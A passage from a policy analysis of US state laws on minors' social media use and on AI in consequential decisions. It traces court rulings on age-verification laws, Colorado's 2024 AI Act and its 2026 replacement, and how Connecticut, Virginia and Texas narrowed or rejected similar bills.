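Legislators may also gain politically from passing a law even if a court blocks it. In the illustrative calculation about risky bills, a broad bill stayed attractive when defeat brought only a small political loss. After the Utah injunction, Governor Cox accused social media companies of putting profits ahead of children and wrote that "Utah will continue to lead the fight" (Axios, *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's social media age restrictions*, 2024). His post presented the defeat as a reason to continue, which suggests how he expected voters to react but doesn't show that he gained support. Utah's officials also appear to have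 wanted a law that worked, since they rewrote the 2023 Act before the judge could rule on it. They had little reason to do that if they only wanted credit for trying.

Disagreement among courts gave states a better reason to persist, but not until 2025. In 2024, when many of the consent laws passed, trial judges mostly ruled for NetChoice. Appeals courts began to help the states in the summer of 2025, when the Fifth Circuit let Mississippi enforce its law. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, attribute part of the shift to a Supreme Court decision that year upholding age checks for pornography sites. Masnick, who opposes these laws, had warned that courts would extend the ruling to other kinds of sites.

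The Georgia decision shows why one state's win in court may not protect other states that copy its law. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a whole law rather than just its use against one company. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a challenger must set out the full range of a law's applications and weigh the unconstitutional ones against the rest. The Eleventh Circuit found that NetChoice had not supplied a full list of its members that the law covered, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). NetChoice lost for lack of evidence, so a better-prepared challenge to the same wording could still succeed. The Ninth Circuit lifted the block on parts of California's design code on similar grounds.

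Ohio's win was also partly procedural. The Sixth Circuit held that NetChoice was not the right party to litigate the rights of children who use social media, and that challengers had failed to prove the law unconstitutional (Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors*, 2026). In October NetChoice previewed a petition to the Supreme Court (MediaPost, *NetChoice To SCOTUS*, 2026).

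Yet about ten weeks after the Ohio ruling, another split panel of the same court said a judge should have blocked Tennessee's consent law during the lawsuit because NetChoice had shown harm from compliance costs and lost speech, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Splits On Tenn. Social Media Age-Verification Law*. MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026) dates the decision to late August. Legislators now have different answers from one appeals court about whether a consent law will survive.

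Each defeat might also have taught legislators which wording to change. The new designs, Utah's switch from consent to privacy settings and its app store amendment all fit that account. But rejected text is harder to learn from than approved text. Hinkle's work on abortion laws found that legislators borrow most heavily from wording that an appeals court has upheld, and until 2025 almost no social media law for minors had won on appeal. States knew several things that judges disliked but had almost no approved wording to copy. Trying one design after another was a reasonable way to look for one that courts would accept, though it was expensive for the companies and the courts.

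### Are states learning at all?

NetChoice criticizes states for passing new versions of laws that courts have already blocked. On its page about the Arkansas cases, it points out that courts had already rejected similar laws, "including this year in Arkansas itself". After the Act 900 ruling, Paul Taske, who speaks for the group on litigation, said that the state "chose to ignore the constitutional options available", and noted that the judge had identified measures outside technology regulation that could serve the state's goals. NetChoice's members would have to comply with these laws, so it has an interest in describing every new version as a repeat of the last. The criticism is fair for the consent laws, but less fair for feature limits or app store checks, which raise different legal questions.

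Nebraska's law covered sites that let account holders "communicate with other account holders and users through posts". Judge John Gerrard found that the First Amendment therefore applied, and that the state had no evidence that platforms in general were causing widespread mental health problems. In *Another Parental-Consent Statute, Another Injunction*, Clay Calvert (2026), who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues from the Nebraska case that lawmakers should focus closely, draft narrowly and support their claims with evidence of a direct causal link between speech and harm. Shelby had made much the same points about Utah's law almost two years earlier.

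Gerrard left in place Nebraska's requirement for a dashboard that lets parents monitor a minor's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). A state that studied the ruling could copy the dashboard requirement and leave out the age checks.

It is hard for states to gather the evidence Calvert called for when courts block their laws before they take effect. Shelby faulted Utah for having no proof that its limits would reduce time online or improve mental health, but Utah could not collect any from its own law because an injunction blocked it before its start date. Legislators elsewhere learned how the Act fared in court but not whether it helped children. The laws in force in Florida and Mississippi could eventually provide evidence of their effects. As of June 2026, Loeb & Loeb had seen little enforcement of laws like these, though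 Florida's attorney general had promised to enforce his state's aggressively.

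## Colorado's AI Act: passed in 2024, repealed in 2026

Colorado's legislators replaced the state's AI Act before any court had decided whether it was constitutional and before the state had enforced it against anyone. In Utah and Arkansas, by contrast, judges blocked the states' social media laws.

### What the 2024 Act required

The Act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about a Colorado resident. The Act's text, *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), lists eight areas in which a decision could be consequential: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful treatment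 or impact that disadvantaged people because of a protected trait, such as age, race, sex or disability.

The Act placed duties on developers, which build or substantially modify high-risk systems, and on deployers, which use them. Both had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Act did not define reasonable care, but if a company complied with the Act's more specific duties and any rules the attorney general issued, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise.

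Suppose a Denver retailer with 200 employees buys software that scores job applications from 0 to 100. Managers interview only applicants who score above 70, so the score is a substantial factor in an employment decision. The software company is the developer and the retailer is the deployer.

The software company would have had to:

- give the retailer documents on the software's intended uses, training data, known limitations and tests for discrimination
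- publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks
- tell the attorney general and its customers within 90 days of finding that the software had probably caused discrimination.

The retailer would have had to:

- run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency
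- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change to the software
- tell applicants, before the decision, that it was using AI and for what purpose
- give rejected applicants the main reasons, the part the score had played, and the type and source of the data behind it
- let them correct wrong data and appeal, with a human reviewer if that was technically feasible
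- tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination.

Now suppose the retailer's yearly review shows that 240 of 600 applicants under 50 (40 percent) scored above 70, but only 40 of 200 applicants aged 50 or over (20 percent) did. The gap would not prove algorithmic discrimination, because the Act covered only unlawful differences and an employer can sometimes justify such a gap. But the retailer would know about the risk, and reasonable care would mean looking for the cause, such as a lower score for older qualifications, and addressing it.

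A rejected applicant aged 55 would have learned how much the software's score affected the decision. If the software had read her 14 years of experience as 4, she could have corrected the mistake and asked for a person to review the decision. She could not have sued under the Act, because only the attorney general could enforce it.

Deployers that had fewer than 50 full-time employees and met certain conditions did not have to run a risk programme, complete impact assessments or publish a statement about their systems. They still had to use reasonable care and send the notices.

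### From signature to repeal

The Senate passed the bill on May 3, 2024, the House passed it on May 8, and Governor Polis signed it on May 17. In a letter, he told legislators he had reservations and urged them to "significantly improve" the law, according to Forman, Glasser and Shah in *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. The legislators had until February 1, 2026, when the main duties were due to begin.

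Companies soon asked for changes. In December 2024, BSA, the software industry's trade association, proposed its own wording in a marked-up copy of the Act, *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). A bill to amend the Act failed in the 2025 regular session. In a special session that August, legislators moved the start date to June 30, 2026, but left the duties unchanged.

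In March 2026 the Colorado AI Policy Work Group proposed to repeal the Act's text and start again. Its *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) is a complete draft bill. The heading includes "Version: KILO", and since Kilo stands for K, the eleventh letter, the group had probably written many earlier versions.

On April 9, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Attorney General Phil Weiser in federal court in Denver. The company made six constitutional claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. xAI argued that the Act would force developers to give up the objective pursuit of truth and promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice.

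The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. It objected to the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which excluded using a high-risk system to widen a company's pool of applicants or customers if the sole purpose was to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. For example, the retailer could have used AI to attract more women applicants without breaching the Act. The department argued that the Act violated the Equal Protection Clause and would make developers "discriminate based on race, sex, religion, and other protected characteristics", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said states could not legally make companies "infect their products with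 woke DEI ideology". This was apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since President Trump's December 2025 executive order against such laws, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

The same afternoon, Weiser and xAI jointly asked the court to pause the case, and Weiser agreed not to enforce the Act, according to Cole, in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. Cole writes that Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the Justice Department join the case and approved the pause within hours. Scace dates the order to April 27 and calls it a temporary restraining order. In both accounts, the state had agreed not to enforce the Act, so the order was not a ruling on xAI's claims.

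Senate President James Coleman and Rodriguez, by then the majority leader, presented the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, to a Senate committee. According to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill was introduced on May 1, passed the Senate on May 7 and the House on May 9, and became law on May 14.

### The old law and the new one

The new law drops the phrase "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and regulates automated decision-making technology, or ADMT. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or recommendation, that helps someone make a decision about a person. The law's duties apply when that output materially influences a consequential decision.

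| Provision | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Test for coverage | Output assists in the decision and could alter the outcome | Output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
| Areas covered | Eight | The same areas without legal services |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Developers' documents | Uses, training data, limits, tests for discrimination, safeguards | Uses, categories of training data, known limits, instructions; notice of material updates |
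| Risk management programme | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessments | Yearly and after substantial changes | Not required; companies keep records for three years |
| Notice before a decision | Normally sent directly to the consumer | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Notice after an adverse decision | Main reasons, AI's contribution, data and its sources | Description of the decision and AI's role within 30 days; data types and sources on request |
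| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Not required |
| Small businesses | Partial exemption under 50 employees | No exemption by size |
| Health care | Narrow exemption for some AI recommendations | Most providers and health plans exempt, except in employment decisions and some notices |
| Chance to fix violations | Defence for companies that found and fixed their own violations and followed a recognised framework | 60 days after a notice, unless the violation was knowing or repeated |
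| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

Under the new law, the Denver retailer must still tell applicants about the software, explain a rejection, correct the 55-year-old's record and, where commercially reasonable, have a trained person reconsider her application. That reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and may not default to the score. But the retailer no longer has to check whether older applicants do worse, or tell the attorney general if it finds that they do.

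If the applicant thinks the software discriminated against her, she can use Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law. The 2026 Act divides responsibility between the retailer and the software company according to each one's fault. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, which a software company might otherwise impose on its customers. The 2024 Act contained neither rule.

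The new law drops the exemption for small businesses, but they lose less than this suggests, because the exemption covered the risk programme, the assessments and the public statement, which the new law doesn't require from anyone. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that a nonprofit or a ten-person company does have to send the notices, whereas California's rules exempt many smaller businesses.

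The 2024 Act would also have required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, unless it was obvious. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which the legislature passed in 2026, has a similar requirement for conversational AI, along with protections for minors.

### The rules and the lawsuit since May

The attorney general must adopt rules on the notices and consumers' rights by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. The 2024 Act had made rules optional, and he had issued none when xAI sued. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, his office filed a draft on August 11, 2026 and planned to circulate a revision by September 23. The revision is dated October 6, less than three weeks before the public hearing on October 26. There was no sign of final rules by early December.

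The August draft would restore some of what the legislature had removed. The 2026 Act requires a description of an adverse decision but, unlike the 2024 Act, does not mention the main reasons for it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) would require companies to disclose "the principal reasons for the outcome". The draft also covers developers' disclosures about testing, which were in the old law but not the new one. It would extend duties to "midstream developers", which come between a tool's original maker and the business that uses it, and set detailed standards for human review, as Byte Back (2026) explained.

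Business groups objected to the rules and the timetable. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions go beyond the statute, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date companies must comply. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that this offer does not bind future decisions, which is a fair point, especially since Weiser's term ends in January 2027 and his successor will do most of the enforcing. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported similar requests from technology and banking groups.

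EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules at the same hearing. The department will have little money to enforce the rules. The legislature gave it $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time job.

*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the lawsuit was still open in early October, with enforcement suspended. The court does not appear to have ruled on xAI's claims by early December. After January 1 it may have little left to decide, because the new law contains no duty of care, no definition of algorithmic discrimination and no diversity exclusion. xAI could still challenge the new disclosure duties as compelled speech.

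In July, two months after Polis signed the replacement, a Trump administration proposal aimed at state AI laws still named the old Colorado law's ban on algorithmic discrimination (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### Why Colorado repealed the Act

The 2024 Act had drafting problems. If a manager at the Denver retailer read every application and only glanced at the software's score, the Act would probably still have applied, because the score assisted in the decision and could have altered it. The company could hardly have known in advance which tools it could use without an impact assessment. Under the 2026 test, the state would have to show that the score affected the outcome. The 2024 Act also left its standard of care undefined, and the attorney general had issued no rules to explain it.

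Pressure from companies and doubts among the Act's own officials are a better explanation than bad drafting for why the legislature gave up the duty of care altogether. Legislators could have narrowed the definitions and required the attorney general to write rules while keeping the duty.

BSA offered its rewrite within seven months of the signing, and business groups were still asking for concessions five months after the repeal. This lobbying is good evidence of what companies wanted, but not of how much they influenced votes. Many of their complaints about the definitions were reasonable, so legislators who agreed with them may not have been giving in to pressure.

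The Act also lacked support from key officials. Polis had asked for changes on the day he signed it, and Weiser, the only person who could enforce it, was "already skeptical of the Act", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Weiser immediately agreed to a pause after the lawsuit. Utah, by contrast, defended its second social media law in court and appealed when it lost.

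xAI and the Justice Department cannot have started the revision. Legislators had tried to amend the Act in 2025 and had then delayed it, and the working group published its draft in March, before xAI sued. The draft already had nearly the same title as the final law and used the same new term, automated decision-making technology, in place of high-risk AI. Federal pressure could still have affected the draft, because the December executive order came first. But nobody needs that order to explain a campaign for changes that began in 2024.

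The lawsuit probably affected the new law's timing more than its content. Earlier attempts to change the Act had failed, and Proskauer saw xAI's suit as a sign of growing concern that legislators would not change it before June 30. The replacement bill appeared a week after the Justice Department's filing and passed both chambers in nine days. But legislators had reason to hurry anyway, because the start date was approaching and the session was about to end. Weiser's promise not to enforce the Act had also made the lawsuit less urgent by the time they voted. Most likely, disagreements within Colorado decided what the new law contained, and the suit made it easier to pass before the deadline.

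If that is right, coercion played only a small part in the repeal. A state with a clearer law and an attorney general willing to defend it might have withstood the same lawsuit, although nobody knows how a court would have ruled on the diversity exclusion.

### A retreat, a balance or a refinement

The repeal can be read as a retreat, and the text of the new law supports that reading on the duty of care, because Colorado removed every provision that made companies look for discrimination before someone complained. An applicant usually sees only her own rejection, so she cannot tell that the software passes older people at half the rate of younger ones, and the new law does not require the retailer to find out.

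Rodriguez has presented the replacement as a workable balance, and the list of sponsors gives him some support. Nine legislators, all Democrats, sponsored the 2024 Act, while 45 sponsored the 2026 bill, including five of the original nine and several Republicans. A coalition that broad is less likely to reopen the law every year, as happened with the 2024 Act. Its breadth also suggests that the 2024 Act's backers had to concede a lot.

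PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the revised law moves the focus from the technology to its outcomes. This is only partly convincing. The notices and the right to human review do depend on an adverse outcome, and the rules on shared fault make existing discrimination law easier to apply to software. But the 2024 Act also focused on an outcome, since its central duty was to prevent discrimination.

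Overall, Colorado reshaped its AI law. The change for rejected applicants can fairly be called a refinement, since they keep most of their rights in a weaker form, but "retreat" is a more accurate word for what changed inside companies.

### No evidence on whether it worked

Zweifel-Keegan describes the 2024 Act as "never implemented", which is true in practice but not quite accurate in law. Most of the 2026 Act, including the repeal, takes effect only on January 1, 2027, so the old Act was still law when its start date of June 30, 2026 passed. The Department of Law cites a section of the old Act as part of its authority to write the new rules. But the attorney general, the only one who could enforce the old Act, had agreed not to.

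As a result, the Act produced no evidence about its effects. Nobody can say whether impact assessments would have caught biased hiring tools, whether the reasonable care standard would have proved too vague for courts to apply, or whether companies would have stopped using AI for Colorado applicants. Evidence on cost is also thin, and Crenshaw complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of the new rules' costs.

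The repeal also removed the best source of future evidence. Under the 2024 Act, the attorney general could have asked for companies' impact assessments, and companies would have had to report discrimination they discovered. The public could not have obtained the assessments through an open-records request, but the state could have used them to judge whether the law was working. The 2026 Act requires the attorney general to report each January, starting in 2028, on enforcement actions and on the chances companies were given to fix violations. These reports don't have to cover how often the software discriminates, and Colorado will receive only two of them unless legislators renew the requirement, which expires on January 1, 2030.

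## What other US states did with Colorado's model

By the time Colorado repealed its AI Act in May 2026, the best-known bills like it in other states had failed or been narrowed. Connecticut's bill had failed twice, Virginia's governor had vetoed another, and a Texas legislator had replaced his own bill with a much narrower one. Colorado's earlier troubles with the Act might explain these outcomes, but the repeal came too late to have caused them. Governor Jared Polis asked for changes on the day he signed the Act, and legislators failed to agree on any in 2025.

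| Date | Other states | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| May 8, 2024 | Connecticut's session ends with no House vote on SB 2 | House passes the AI Act |
| March 14, 2025 | Texas sponsor files HB 149 in place of HB 1709 | Act signed, with the governor asking for changes |
| March 24, 2025 | Virginia's governor vetoes HB 2094 | No change |
| June 2025 | Connecticut's second SB 2 dies; Texas's governor signs HB 149 | First attempt to amend the Act has failed |
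| Early May 2026 | Connecticut's legislature has passed SB 5 | Act delayed to June 30; working group has proposed a replacement |
| May 14, 2026 | | Governor signs the repeal |

### Connecticut's three attempts

Connecticut's bill is older than Colorado's law. Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, introduced SB 2 in early 2024. It would have required impact assessments, notices to consumers, and reasonable care by developers and deployers of high-risk AI to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Senate passed it 24 to 12 that April. Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened a veto, and the House never voted on it.

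Maroney also led a working group in which legislators from more than 40 states compared ideas for AI bills. Its members included Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, whose bill had much the same structure and definitions as Maroney's, and Giovanni Capriglione of Texas and Michelle Maldonado of Virginia, who later sponsored bills of the same type. The "Colorado model" was largely a shared draft that Colorado enacted first, so a Virginia bill resembling Colorado's Act could have existed even if Colorado had passed nothing. Maroney's text, like that of Washington's privacy bill, failed in its home state but became law in another.

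Lamont said he did not want Connecticut to be the first state with such a law, and doubted that fifty states should each write their own. Nine days after Connecticut's session ended, Polis signed Colorado's Act, so Connecticut would no longer be first. Lamont still opposed Maroney's second bill in 2025, warning about a patchwork of state rules and its effect on growth. Either going first had never been his main objection, or Colorado's example did not reassure him.

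The 2025 bill, again called SB 2, began as a broad high-risk framework. By the time the Senate passed it, it dealt mainly with transparency, according to *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum. The House let that version die as well. But that year Connecticut enacted SB 1295, which amended the state's privacy law to address automated decisions with serious effects on consumers.

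Connecticut passed an AI law, SB 5, in 2026 on its third attempt. It requires employers to tell workers about the AI tools that guide hiring, promotion and firing, and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) reports that a company can cite a bias audit in its defence but doesn't have to run one.

Connecticut's regular session ended on May 6, 2026, eight days before Polis signed the repeal, so SB 5 was almost certainly not a response to it. Legislators could have seen the draft that Colorado's working group published in March, which dropped the duty of care. But Connecticut's Senate had already accepted a bill mostly about transparency a year earlier, when Colorado's duty of care was still due to take effect. The governor's opposition is the simpler explanation for the change.

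### Virginia's veto

Virginia's HB 2094, which Maldonado sponsored, passed both chambers narrowly in February 2025. It kept most of Colorado's Act, including a duty of reasonable care, risk management programmes, impact assessments, notices, and a chance to correct data and appeal decisions. Like Colorado, Virginia would have left enforcement to the attorney general.

Virginia's bill differed from Colorado's Act mainly in which systems it covered. It classed a system as high-risk only if the system was specifically intended to make consequential decisions autonomously or to be a substantial factor in them. Suppose managers at the Denver retailer had started pasting applications into a general-purpose chatbot and asking it to rank them. Colorado's Act would probably have covered this because its coverage depended on how a company used the system, but Virginia's bill probably would not have,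 because nobody had built the chatbot for hiring.

Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on March 24, 2025. He argued that it would reduce jobs and investment in Virginia, that small firms without legal departments would struggle most to comply, and that existing laws already covered discrimination and privacy. These are mostly arguments from competition, and Youngkin could have made all of them if Colorado had never acted. He had no results from Colorado to cite, because its Act was not in force.

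Some opponents of broad AI bills compared them to the European Union's AI Act. According to Gluck and colleagues, civil society groups replied that Colorado's Act and Virginia's bill were much narrower than the EU law and shared only some definitions and structure with it. So some of the arguments against Virginia's bill may have come from Europe's example rather than Colorado's.

### Texas narrows its own bill

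Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas, filed HB 1709 in December 2024. It put a duty of reasonable care on developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems and required impact assessments. His sponsorship suggested that Colorado's model might spread beyond Democratic states. After strong opposition from business and free-market groups, Capriglione filed a replacement, HB 149, in March 2025. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

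HB 149 bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but it has no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and doesn't require impact assessments. A worse outcome for one group is not enough by itself to prove intent. If the Denver retailer moved to Dallas and its software passed older applicants at half the rate of younger ones, the state would have to show that someone intended this. That would be hard to show for most biased hiring tools, because they pick up the bias from old data without anyone choosing it.

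Texas kept some of Colorado's protections for companies. Under the new law, a company that complied with the law's provisions is presumed to have used reasonable care, and a company that fixes a violation and follows a recognised risk management framework has a defence. In Colorado's Act these provisions softened a broad duty, which Texas dropped. Texas also added a sandbox, a programme in which companies can test AI under state supervision with some rules relaxed.

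Texas sets stricter limits on AI use by its own agencies than by companies. Gluck and colleagues compare some of these limits to the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices.

| Provision | Virginia HB 2094 | Texas HB 149 | Connecticut SB 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No; bans intentional discrimination | No |
| Impact assessments or audits | Required | Not required | Optional; an audit can help in a company's defence |
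| Notice to people affected | Yes | Mainly from government agencies | Yes, in employment |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Result | Vetoed, 2025 | In force, 2026 | Enacted, 2026 |

Texas clearly reshaped Colorado's model, but the evidence that events in Colorado caused this is weak. Capriglione cut the duty of care five months before Colorado delayed its Act. By then Colorado's governor had publicly criticised the Act just after signing it, which gave opponents in Texas a useful argument, but they also had plenty of others.

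The three governors most involved had similar doubts. Lamont threatened a veto, Youngkin issued one, and Polis signed with a letter asking for changes. If Polis had vetoed the bill in May 2024, no state would have enacted a broad duty of care for high-risk AI. Support for this type of law was therefore weak from the start, and a visible failure in Colorado was not needed to stop its spread.

### What the counts show

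Gluck and colleagues tracked 210 bills from 2025, in 42 states, that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. About 9 percent had become law or were awaiting a governor's decision in October. Twenty-four of the 210 dealt with high-risk AI or automated decisions. Five of those advanced beyond one chamber, 19 never got past introduction, and none became a new stand-alone law.

The failure of all 24 bills is not strong evidence by itself that states rejected Colorado's approach, because most bills fail. If each had the average bill's 9 percent chance of passing, there would be about a 10 percent chance that all 24 failed (0.91^24). The evidence is stronger when combined with the changes in Connecticut and Texas, where sponsors dropped particular duties from their bills to win votes.

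Other states adopted Colorado's terms more readily than its duties. Utah's SB 226 uses the idea of high-risk interactions to determine when a company must tell customers they are dealing with generative AI. Montana's SB 212 requires a risk management policy for AI that runs critical infrastructure, though a plan written for federal rules is enough. Arkansas, Kentucky and Texas used a similar structure in laws on government AI. Several of these states have Republican legislatures, so the definitions crossed party lines more easily than the duty of care.

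Researchers at Brown University and the ACLU looked at wording more systematically. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, collected 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. They compared each one with three model bills, which are templates that outside groups write for legislators to adapt:

- a bill that Workday, a human resources software company, reportedly developed and promoted
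- the Online Civil Rights Act, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law
- the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together conservative legislators and businesses.

They split each bill into sentences and ignored any shorter than ten words. A program then scored the similarity of each pair of sentences from 0 to 100 percent, based on how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 percent or more.

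| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The number of bills resembling Workday's model fell from five to one. In March 2024 the news site The Record had reported that legislators in several states were using the company's text, and Pham and colleagues think that this coverage, and advocacy against the model, may partly explain the fall. If so, sponsors were avoiding the template because of who wrote it, rather than because of how any law had turned out.

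The numbers are very small, and the 2025 figure covers less than four months. It is also unclear who copied whom. Three bills from 2023 resembled Workday's model before it became public, so Workday may have shared its text privately or borrowed from those bills. Connecticut's SB 2, which The Record had listed among the similar bills, fell short of the study's threshold for similarity.

The study did not compare bills with Colorado's Act, so it cannot show how much of the Act other states copied. One of its categories covers impact assessments, audits and notices for high-risk AI, and includes 2025 bills from Georgia, Iowa, Maryland and Vermont. That category's share of all bills rose from 11.4 percent in 2024 to 16.8 percent in early 2025, the first session after Colorado's law passed. The title of Iowa's bill contains the phrase "protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems",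 which also appears in the title of Colorado's Act, so Iowa's drafters probably copied it.

Introducing a bill commits a state to little, and many AI bills would require little even if they passed. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, searched about 1.45 million state bills and identified 3,124 on AI. A language model classified each one, with checks by people. Of these bills, 61.7 percent were regulatory, about a quarter were purely procedural (setting up task forces, studies or reports), and about 13 percent promoted AI. A simple count of AI bills would not change if a state replaced a duty-of-care bill with one that set up a task force.

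*Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026) compared pairs of states to test which follow which, and found that economic capacity and professional institutions drove states to adopt AI policy, while geographic proximity did not. This fits Volden's finding that professional legislatures learn more from failure. It also suggests that Colorado's neighbours are not especially likely to follow it. But the study is about AI security in state government, and states may adopt rules for their own computers for different reasons than they adopt rules for employers and banks.

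### Notices and chatbots

Legislators who gave up on a duty of care usually turned to disclosure. Eight of the 2025 laws and regulations that Gluck and colleagues reviewed require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI or when AI is involved in a decision about them. By May 2026, Colorado, Connecticut, California, Illinois and New York City all had or were about to have some disclosure requirement for AI in employment, according to Bloomberg Government. Jennifer Betts, a lawyer who advises employers, said legislatures had settled on the idea that the best protection is "to let them know what you're doing".

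Adam Klein, who represents workers, doubted that notices would help much. He argued that AI is now in so many systems that a notice about it tells people very little, and that even the companies using these tools often don't know whether the tools discriminate. But he did expect the information to build up over time and eventually expose some companies. Privacy law has relied on notices since the 1970s, and critics have long made a similar complaint that this leaves consumers to protect themselves by reading documents.

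A few states kept stronger duties by adding them to existing law. California's privacy agency wrote rules on automated decisions, and New Jersey proposed rules under its privacy law that would make companies disclose whether they had evaluated a system for accuracy, fairness or bias. Some of these efforts began before Colorado's Act. California's civil rights agency also adopted rules that let employers use evidence of an audit to defend themselves against a discrimination claim. Such rules give companies a reason to run audits even if the state cannot pass an audit requirement, and some lawyers described California's to Bloomberg Government as a "backdoor mandate" for audits. Connecticut's SB 5 takes the same approach.

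Chatbots were the other main subject. Seven chatbot bills passed at least one chamber in 2025 and five were enacted, compared with none in 2024. Six of the seven require the operator to tell users that they are not talking to a human. The details vary:

- California requires a reminder every three hours when the user is a minor
- New York requires companies that offer AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services
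- Utah bars mental health chatbots from promoting products during a conversation unless they label the promotion as advertising.

Lawsuits made the chatbot bills more urgent. A Florida mother sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI after her teenage son killed himself, and two parents in Texas sued over explicit conversations with their children. In 2026, Georgia's Republican governor signed a chatbot bill and Colorado's legislature passed one. In California, five more bills advanced through committees in a single week, according to LexBlog (2026).

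These laws deal with manipulation, self-harm and deception, and don't protect a job applicant whom software has unfairly rejected, so they aren't reshaped versions of Colorado's Act. They grew out of the same concern for children that drove the social media laws, and would probably have spread even if Colorado had kept its duty of care.

Some legislators also held on to the broader approach. In the week of Colorado's repeal, LexBlog recorded a new bill in New Jersey that would bar the use of automated decision systems in ways that produce a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. On that point it is stricter than Colorado's Act, which required only reasonable care. New York bills on automated lending decisions and a California bill on automated employment decisions were also advancing. These bills are some evidence that the broader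 approach persisted, but none had become law, and the New York and California bills are much narrower than Colorado's Act, which covered eight areas.

### Lobbying and party politics

Industry lobbying explains much of the retreat from audits and assessments. The Chamber of Progress, whose members include Amazon and OpenAI, was among the groups that urged Colorado to drop its audit mandates, and Bloomberg Government credits pressure from technology companies with helping to move states towards disclosure. The same companies operate in every state, so Connecticut, Texas and Colorado could have made similar changes without their legislators watching each other.

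But companies also lobbied against Colorado's bill in 2024 and lost, so lobbying alone cannot explain why similar bills failed elsewhere. It probably worked best where the governor already agreed with the companies, as in Virginia and Connecticut.

Research on earlier AI bills suggests this resistance was growing before Colorado acted. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. At first both parties supported AI bills, partly because neither party was yet identified with the issue. Agreement became harder as lobbyists coordinated more and legislators began debating stronger rules.

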